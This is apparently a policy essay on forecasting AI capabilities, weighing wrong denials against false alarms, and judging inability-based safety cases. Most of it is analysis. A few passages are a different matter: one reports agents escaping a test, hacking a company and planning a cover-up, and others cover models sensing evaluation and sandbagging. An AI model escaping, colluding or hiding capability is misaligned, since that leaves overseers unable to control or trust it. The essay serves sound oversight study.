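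More cautious forecasts from the time did better. A group studying the US Air Force's future needs estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and that held up. The American translation committee's doubts about useful machine translation also held up, as did Lighthill's doubts about highly general systems in the twentieth century.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Software can match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as looking for signs of cancer on a scan, but radiologists also deal with unusual cases, talk to other doctors and perform procedures.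 In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

Carmakers made even more specific promises. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. None of these predictions came true on time. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities, so anyone who had concluded that driverless taxis were impossible was wrong too.

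### Digital and physical tasks

These forecasts have erred in both directions. The field's founders overestimated AI for decades, and the 2016 survey was wrong about equally often in each direction. Since 2021, most errors in the scored forecasts have been underestimates, mainly about tasks that a system can do entirely on a computer and that examiners can mark as right or wrong.

There are reasons to expect this pattern. A developer can have a model attempt millions of mathematics problems, check the answers automatically and train it on the successes. A robot learns more slowly because each attempt takes time and may break something. A self-driving car that makes the right decision 99% of the time is far too dangerous to sell. The linguist Steven Pinker, whom Karnofsky quotes, wrote in 1994 that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" for AI, citing lifting a pencil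 and walking across a room among his examples.

The evidence on physical tasks is thinner. Only three of the 32 milestones in Grace's surveys involved moving things in the real world (folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a 5-kilometre race), and only laundry folding was forecast to be reached by 2023. The case that people overestimate AI at physical work therefore depends mostly on well-known promises about self-driving cars, which are also a selected sample. Rapid progress in robotics could make today's caution look as mistaken as the 2022 forecasts about mathematics.

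Not all digital work is easy for AI, either. Epoch's tasks were digital, as were telephone banking and Angry Birds in the 2016 survey. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says the newest Claude model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but that important gaps remain. A denial about a digital task is therefore most likely to be proved wrong soon when a computer can check the result, and least likely when success depends on a manager's judgement. Some of the tasks that worry governments most are partly digital and partly physical. For example, an AI system can design a virus on a computer, but someone still has to grow it.

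## What do wrong denials cost, and what do wrong alarms cost?

For an official, the consequences of mistakes about AI matter more than how often people make them. A wrong denial can waste time that people could have spent preparing, leave gaps in the rules, damage trust in the experts who made it, and persuade others to stay out of a debate they should have joined. A wrong alarm can misdirect money, delay useful systems, give developers free advertising, and draw attention from harms that are already happening. All eight effects are plausible, but the evidence that a particular error caused any of them is mostly weak.

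### Lost preparation time

The best example comes from maintainers of free software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, on AI-generated security reports. At first the reports were so obviously wrong that "it didn't really worry us". In early 2026 they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was soon spending hours a day on them.

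The developers were right about the reports they had seen, but those reports poorly predicted the next ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on known Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working attacks. Anyone who concluded that AI could find flaws but not exploit them would have had one model generation to prepare.

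Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which gave some defenders extra time. Eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix flaws in their software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. About two months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

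None of this proves that low expectations harmed the Linux developers. Kroah-Hartman doesn't say they would have recruited more people if they had expected better reports, and many free software projects have little money for preparation anyway. The British cyber assessments contain clearer denials, but there seems to be no public case of an organisation that relied on one and then suffered an attack it could have prevented.

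### Gaps in the rules

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. This is the closest case, but a poor example of the harm a denial can do, because the Commission hadn't denied anything about what such models could do.

The gap also caused less delay than it might seem. The rules that legislators later added began to apply almost three years after ChatGPT came out, but only a year after the Act became law. A better draft might therefore have saved only about a year, plus the time negotiators spent arguing over the new rules. That argument held up the talks in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models.

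### Loss of trust in experts

Samuel Bowman argues that researchers can lose the trust of people who already run AI systems by understating what those systems can do. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications, and a researcher has good evidence that it treats some applicants unfairly. To discourage the company from using it, the researcher might make the broader claim that the system doesn't understand language. But the company can see that the system does what the company needs, so it would have little reason to trust the researcher and would be unlikely to listen to the claim that the system is harmful, even if that claim is true. The danger is greatest when the harm falls on someone else, because the company sees the benefits every day and may never see the damage.

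A rough calculation shows how much the company ought to discount the warning. Suppose it is 80% sure that the researcher is reliable, and that reliable researchers are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones half the time. After one clear mistake, the company should be only 44% sure that the researcher is reliable. But the chance that the researcher's next warning is true falls much less, from 82% to 68%, which is still high enough to deserve an investigation. Bowman's prediction that companies will stop listening therefore depends on some further cause, such as repeated mistakes or a company that would rather not know.

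Bowman doesn't test his argument, and there is some evidence that people can separate a critic's good claims from the bad ones. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Bregman credits Chomsky, Bender and Gebru with true warnings about biased training data, energy use and large volumes of machine-made text. Yet he takes their central belief to be that AI progress would soon hit a wall, and he says this belief "has completely collapsed". But Bregman has no hiring system to defend, so his example is weak evidence about the companies Bowman had in mind.

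### Withdrawal from the debate

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the American left of withdrawing from the debate about AI. He argued that many left-wing writers had noticed that language models predict the next word and concluded that AI couldn't amount to much. The novelist Cory Doctorow, for example, called it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Someone who believes this sees nothing to prepare for and needs only to expose the trick or wait for the investment bubble to burst. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 forecast that AI's improvement "will stall", but within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a stronger model.

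Kagan-Kans's main figure comes from a trade association of political consultants, which found that 44% of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This doesn't show that essays about autocomplete caused the difference, because the two groups may also differ in age, budget or what their clients will accept.

The essay itself names exceptions, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress on AI regulation. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then proposed a moratorium on data centres (Transformer, *AI populism's safety problem*). In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI (Phillips 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*).

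The journalist Brian Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, pointing to polls in which Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns against data centres, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans and calls the habit of dismissing AI "a real political liability". Yet Bracy's organisation leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that has made progress on AI rules in California. So the left as a whole did not withdraw from the debate; at most, some of its writers stopped discussing what future systems might do.

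*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), published in Tech Policy Press six days after Kagan-Kans's essay, shows that critics can acknowledge AI's abilities and keep their objections. Salvaggio accepts that the models can now write software and correct it until it works. He still thinks "stochastic parrots" is the right description, and he thinks better performance makes some problems worse. If a government automates benefits decisions, for example, officials may check the software less carefully as it seems more reliable, and someone may lose money because of an error that nobody can trace. Salvaggio holds the view that Kagan-Kans blames for the withdrawal but hasn't withdrawn, so the view alone can't cause it.

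In September, The Nation, one of the magazines Kagan-Kans had criticised, published an essay making a similar complaint. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test that summer, worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face, and used message boards they had built to plan a cover-up. Futrelle says a surprisingly large number of progressive critics dismissed such reports as marketing. Some said the same of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Futrelle reasonably asks how someone who attacks a company while resigning from it could be advertising it.

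Futrelle doesn't count these critics or show that their reaction changed any policy. People who dismiss a warning also haven't necessarily left the debate. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), to criticising a panel Sanders held on existential threats from AI. The evidence supports the claim that some people who think AI is a trick were slow to accept reports of what it had done, which is narrower than Kagan-Kans's claim.

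### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-documented case of a possible false alarm is OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version because people might misuse it, to write fake news, for example. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits.

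When the largest version came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already available. But the concern about misuse had some basis, because another group had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

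Withholding GPT-2 could not have achieved much for long. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* says the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that Nvidia had trained a version about five times as large. The delay also did little harm. Researchers who could not afford to train their own model waited up to nine months for the largest version, but they had smaller ones to work with throughout. By July one developer had used GPT-2 to build a tool that completed programmers' code.

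OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He also feared that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act. His objection is reasonable, because a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. But the replications and the credibility scores suggest that OpenAI could have released the largest version a few months earlier at little extra risk.

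### Free advertising

The day after OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised many academics' complaint that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, applauded the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted".

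OpenAI got publicity, but nobody seems to have measured what it was worth, and publicity doesn't prove that a warning was insincere. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said of Claude Mythos that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified this time.

The GPT-2 episode made the later warning about Mythos easier to dismiss. When Anthropic released its Mythos-class model to the public, Marcus recalled GPT-2 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and wrote that the company had "once again played the media like a fiddle". He was right that the same claim had brought attention before. But Anthropic had said from the start that it would release such models once it had safeguards, and Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. People who remember one exaggerated warning may discount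 a better-supported one, which is the reverse of Bowman's problem.

Exaggerated claims may also lead people to use systems that aren't ready. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care. That is plausible, but the effect of frightening claims is hard to separate from that of ordinary sales talk.

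### Misdirected money

The clearest example of spending prompted by alarm about AI is from the 1980s. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse, and other governments feared that Japan would dominate the industry. Britain set up the Alvey programme, which cost about £350 million, ten years after James Lighthill's survey had helped to shrink British AI research. The United States spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main goals.

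The link between alarm and spending is fairly strong in the British case, because the government set up the committee that proposed the programme in direct response to Japan's plans. The American initiative also had military aims. Not all of this money was wasted, since both programmes trained researchers and supported useful work in computing.

Nobody yet knows whether the alarm behind more recent spending was false. Bowman noted that one foundation alone had given more than $200 million for research on catastrophic AI risks. If those fears are unfounded, he wrote, correcting them would free the money for other uses and make regulators less likely to stifle useful technology.

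### Attention to present harms

In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported the results in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They were testing a common criticism of extinction warnings, that the warnings distract people from harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. An essay in Scientific American listed these harms as the real threat from AI.

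This is the best causal evidence on any of the eight costs, and it goes against the critics. But it concerns what the public thinks after reading a short text. Ministers and newspaper editors have limited time, and may have to drop one subject to take up another. Phillips mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute moved from ethical concerns to cyber attacks and catastrophic risks. Official attention did shift in that case, but the danger from AI hacking was hardly a false alarm.

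### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule can help an official weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the probability of some harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a protective measure, and *r* the share of the loss the measure would avert. The expected cost is *pL* without the measure and *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it. The measure is worth taking when it lowers the expected cost, which happens when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

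Suppose a group of hospitals could spend £10 million on better separation between its computer networks. An automated attack would cost the group £500 million, and the measure would avert 40% of that, or £200 million. The measure is therefore worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 10/200, or 5%. If analysts call the attack "unlikely", which means 25 to 35% on the British yardstick, the measure saves £50 million to £70 million on average. Even "highly unlikely" would justify it. But if the analysts write that AI "cannot" carry out such an attack, a reader will put the probability at zero, at which no measure is worth buying.

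With the same figures, the wrong denial costs 19 times as much as the wrong alarm. If the hospitals buy the protection and no attack comes, they lose £10 million. If they don't buy it and the attack comes, they lose £500 million instead of £310 million, a difference of £190 million.

Other figures give different answers.

| Cost of measure | Loss | Share averted | Threshold | Does "unlikely" justify it? |
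|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £500 million | 40% | 5% | Yes |
| £60 million | £500 million | 40% | 30% | Depends where in the range |
| £80 million | £500 million | 40% | 40% | No |
| £10 million | £50 million | 40% | 50% | No |
| £10 million | £500 million | 5% | 40% | No |
| £10 million | £20 million | 40% | 125% | No, and nor would certainty |

When a measure is expensive or the possible loss is small, a wrong alarm can be worse than a wrong denial. An official who always chooses caution will sometimes spend £10 million to prevent an £8 million loss.

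### Where the rule breaks down

The share of the loss that a measure would avert is often the hardest figure to estimate. OpenAI could withhold its own copy of GPT-2, but not the copies that other groups had made, so the share was probably small. In the hospital example, a measure that averted 2% of the loss would be worth buying only if the attack were certain.

The probability and the loss may be little better than guesses. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark thinks people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. If informed estimates of the probability of an attack range from 1% to 20%, they fall on both sides of a 5% threshold, and the official may do better to pay for a test that narrows the range before deciding.

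Very large losses make the rule almost useless. If the loss were £1 trillion, the rule would approve the £10 million measure at any probability above 0.0025%. Nobody can distinguish a probability that low from one ten times smaller. The rule would then approve nearly every proposal, including some that conflict with each other.

Some costs also last much longer than officials intend. Clark warns that governments seldom give up powers once they have them, so an emergency measure may still be in force decades after the emergency. In a passage reproduced in *GPT2 five years on*, he recommends choosing a few policies that would be good in any future rather than betting confidently on one kind of risk. He still supports the GPT-2 paper's recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do. But waiting can also lead to harm that nobody can repair.

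The rule adds up costs and losses as if they all fell on the same person. When a safeguard mainly protects strangers, the developer paying for it will spend less than the rule recommends unless a law requires more.

Officials who follow the rule should also expect to look foolish fairly often. If they act on threats that each have a 6% chance of happening, about 94 in 100 will come to nothing. People may then stop cooperating, which reduces the share of the loss that the next measure can avert. Phillips points out that the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf was real. Officials can limit the damage by publishing the probability when they act, so that people know most of the threats will never happen.

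## What would show that an AI system cannot do something?

A developer that says its model cannot cause a certain harm is in effect asking officials to treat the probability of the model causing that harm as close to zero. Its main evidence is usually that the model failed a set of tests. This shows only that one group of testers didn't get the model to succeed with the tools and time they had, and somebody else might. Test failures can still support a limited claim about what a model can't do if the testers tried hard enough and the claim acknowledges that people who try harder might succeed.

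### Getting more out of a model

If testers ask a model to break into a small company's computer network and it fails, they should work through the usual elicitation methods before concluding that it can't do it.

The easiest check is to change the prompt. The model may have refused, given up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, and clearer instructions can often fix such problems. The effect of a new prompt is hard to predict. Victor Taelin lost $10,000 because someone found a better prompt, but *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which changing only the agent's standing instructions lowered its score by 2.3 percentage points.

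Testers can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and run it inside other software, known as a scaffold or harness. In Lin and colleagues' tests, tools added 3.3 points and a long-term memory added 5.6. Sometimes the gain is much larger. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), more capable models built scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, work out what different people believed or wanted. With these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat its unaided score in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.275, which is more than a quarter of the scale if scores run from 0 to 1. It still tended to fail when people were deceiving each other about beliefs several layers deep.

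More computing time may help too. Testers usually limit how much text a model can produce, and a model that hits the limit gets the same score as one that had no workable approach. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests that gave models larger limits, summaries that let them continue long tasks, and repeated chances to resubmit an answer. The researchers considered their results a conservative lower bound because they used a single scaffold and no elaborate search methods. Extra computing helped little on HealthBench, a medical test, possibly because the models lacked the required knowledge.

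Allowing an AI system several attempts at a task can greatly change its score. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72. The higher score is fairer if users can easily pick out the best of several answers.

The most demanding method is further training on examples of the task, which the DNA model Evo 1 needed before it could design working viruses.

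Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) illustrates this with nine factors, including tools. If testers get 90% of the possible performance on each factor, and the factors multiply, they will see only 39% of what the system can do (0.9⁹). At 95% on each, they will see 63%. These figures are only a rough guide because real factors interact. For example, a good prompt can sometimes make up for a missing tool.

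Two groups can also get very different results from similar models. In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the previous version of Sonnet on the same part. Anthropic warned that the scores were not directly comparable, but didn't explain why.

### What a run of failures rules out

Even with good elicitation, a few failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is one minus the *n*th root of 0.05. The bound is about 26% after ten straight failures and about 3% after 100.

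The bound is the highest success rate that fits the results reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. But an official worried about misuse needs to know what could happen if the rate is near the bound. The table shows the chance that an attacker with 50 independent tries would succeed at least once at such a rate.

| Failures in a row, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
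|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, testers would need about 2,900 failures in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost a median of $168 each. At that price, the attacker would spend $8,400 on the 50 tries, and the testers would spend about $490,000.

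These figures assume that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. If a fault in the testers' software blocked every run, they would learn little more from 100 failures than from one. If the attacker's tries would all fail for the same reason, 78% is far too high. The figures also assume that the attacker uses the model no better than the testers did, can fail without serious consequences, and can tell when a try has worked. The last assumption is reasonable for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a stolen password opens the account, but less so for biology, where failures can be hard to notice.

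### The five steps of an inability argument

Engineers in other industries set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest safety case for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument therefore has to hold with the model's safeguards switched off.

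Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking. The developer first defines who might do what harm, and to whom. In their main example, a model helps someone without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They want developers to test at least the easiest harmful uses, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference makes sense for people but is riskier for AI, because models that can prove new theorems still fail at some easy questions about pictures. Goemans and colleagues accept that the list of harms may miss entirely new kinds of attack, so they want monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Neither helps much once people have downloaded their own copies.

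The developer then breaks the harm into the tasks it requires, such as finding a flaw and exploiting it. If a task is necessary, failure at that task alone prevents the harm. But a person or another program may be able to do what the model can't. For example, even if Claude could not have made the main decisions in the 2025 espionage campaign, the break-ins would still have happened, because people made those decisions.

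Nobody can responsibly let a model attack a real power station, so the developer tests it on proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver hacks a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The developer also needs scores from people, to know what separates a novice from an apprentice. A proxy meant to show that a model cannot do the real task should be easier than that task, because failure at something harder shows very little. A company that wants to release a model has a commercial incentive to choose proxies unfairly, by picking tasks the model does badly.

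The fourth step is to add a safety margin for people who get more out of the model than the testers did. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of the challenges, and better elicitation might add 25 percentage points. The developer should stop relying on the argument once the model solves 35%. The size of the margin should depend on the attacker. A novice will probably use the ordinary product, whereas a state may have a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. Under Microsoft's safety framework, testing should reflect the resources available to likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the framework at 75%, partly because Microsoft didn't say what resources it assumed those attackers would have.

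Finally, the developer sets a date for retesting, because people will find better prompts and build better scaffolds even if the model stays the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. A claim about a company's "models" in general needs more frequent tests than a claim about one model, since each new model may do better than the last.

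The argument works only if all five steps are sound. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 59% chance. On the British yardstick that is "likely", which is much weaker than "cannot". If a step fails, the harm may never happen, but the developer has lost its reason for ruling it out. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as either true or false, but suggested that later versions attach probabilities.

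### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Since September 2023, many developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules that tie safeguards to capability levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven commit the developer to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. A developer that can argue its model is below a threshold doesn't have to add the safeguards for that level.

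Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. People could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly". OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, so a model could cross it without adding anything to what other chatbots already offer.

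Until May 2025, Anthropic had judged that each of its models fell short of its threshold. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached it. In one of Anthropic's trials, plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high when people wrote them with Opus 4 as when people had only the internet. The new safeguards included better protection against theft of the model and programs that screened conversations for dangerous content. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these safeguards, because it still thought that model was below the threshold.

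OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on its own virtual computer. The company applied the safeguards for "High" capability as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier that year, it had described versions of its deep research system without safeguards as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

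These decisions shifted the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to showing that it is not. A weak test therefore favours adding safeguards, where before it favoured release without them. But "cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 2% chance of having the capability or one with a 60% chance. The laboratory trial from that summer, in which AI gave novices at most modest help, suggests that both companies were acting on a possibility rather than a proven danger.

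Developers can also change what their frameworks require. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its framework had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, even if no other company did, when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

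### Do companies' test results support their conclusions?

Critics have complained that developers often publish test results without explaining why those results show that a model is safe. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI reported its o3 model's results on four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold and didn't say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, but it published results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

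Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore doubts that auditors have much to verify yet.

A developer can be right about a model even if its published argument is poor. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then the model had done too well on most autonomy tests for them to show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the model's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Even if 16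 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no", up to 17% of the staff could still disagree, by the same calculation as for failed tries.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if that report had been its only evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research.

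### METR's October 2026 review

By summer 2026 METR's own tests were becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that every public model METR had tried had failed, so the results could not show the limit of what it could do. METR still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and on errors it had seen, such as choosing poor measures of success.

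On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's next claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training worked well.

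The same reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

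If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do harm, its developer has to make the case again for each more capable model. METR had relied on the same reason a year earlier for the much weaker Claude Opus 4, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Good safeguards might have carried over from one model to the next, at least for a while.

The margin may already be shrinking. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

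### Models that suspect a test

In work described in December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models increasingly show signs of suspecting that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives this as one of several reasons for concern about oversight. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

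A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most for tests of how it behaves. The model may act more carefully, and testers may then overestimate how safely it will act elsewhere. The suspicion undermines a test of ability only if the model also does worse on purpose. Suspicion alone isn't evidence of that, since most people try harder when they know they are taking an exam.

Further training is a partial check for deliberate underperformance. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Training on a few good worked examples was often enough. But the researchers had created the hidden ability themselves, and one that arose differently might be harder to bring out. Goemans and colleagues also warn that the method can fail if the examples are poor or don't suit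 the model.

### When is an inability argument still reasonable?

It is reasonable to conclude that a model cannot do a harmful task when it fails by a wide margin at much easier ones. GPT-2 failed to add three and five, and it is hard to imagine a scaffold that would have let it attack a company's network on its own. The conclusion can also be reasonable for a system with a narrow function. A program that only turns speech into text can't order DNA unless someone connects it to other software that can.

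The evidence needed also depends on the attacker and the type of release. Testers can imitate a novice using an ordinary chatbot fairly well, so many failures in such a test are good evidence about novices, but poor evidence about a state that can retrain the model on its own data. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond to a mistake by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It can't do this with a model that anyone can download, so the safety margin for that model should be larger from the start.

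The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is weakest for the most capable general models, which already do well on many of the available tests. Their developers could instead try to show that safeguards would prevent harm even if a model had the capability. METR's October review suggests that Anthropic, at least, had not yet made that case convincingly.

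## How should a policy document state what AI may be able to do?

A policy document can state what AI may be able to do by naming an event, a date and a probability, and by listing the evidence that would change the estimate. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have written this way for decades, and psychologists have tested how readers understand such statements. But clear wording doesn't make an estimate accurate, and officials may ignore even a good estimate, so governments also need policies that work reasonably well when the forecast is wrong.

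### Kent's scale and its successors

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

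Kent proposed a scale that tied words to numbers. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, objected that numbers would make a judgement look more exact than it was. The poets mostly won at the time, but official scales now exist. American intelligence agencies have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), last revised substantially in 2015, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, has another.

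| Scale | "Unlikely" or nearest term | "Likely" or nearest term | Lowest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 20 to 40% | 63 to 87% | 2 to 12% |
| ICD 203, 2015 | 20 to 45% | 55 to 80% | 1 to 5% |
| Climate panel, 2010 | 0 to 33% | 66 to 100% | 0 to 1% |

An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not", and an analyst using the British yardstick would call it a "realistic possibility". Anyone who borrows a sentence from another country's assessment should check which scale its writers used.

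Two other rules in ICD 203 would improve documents about AI. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability". They should also explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgement. The British cyber assessment of January 2024 assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI". Under the second rule, it would have had to explain how a breakthrough would change its forecasts.

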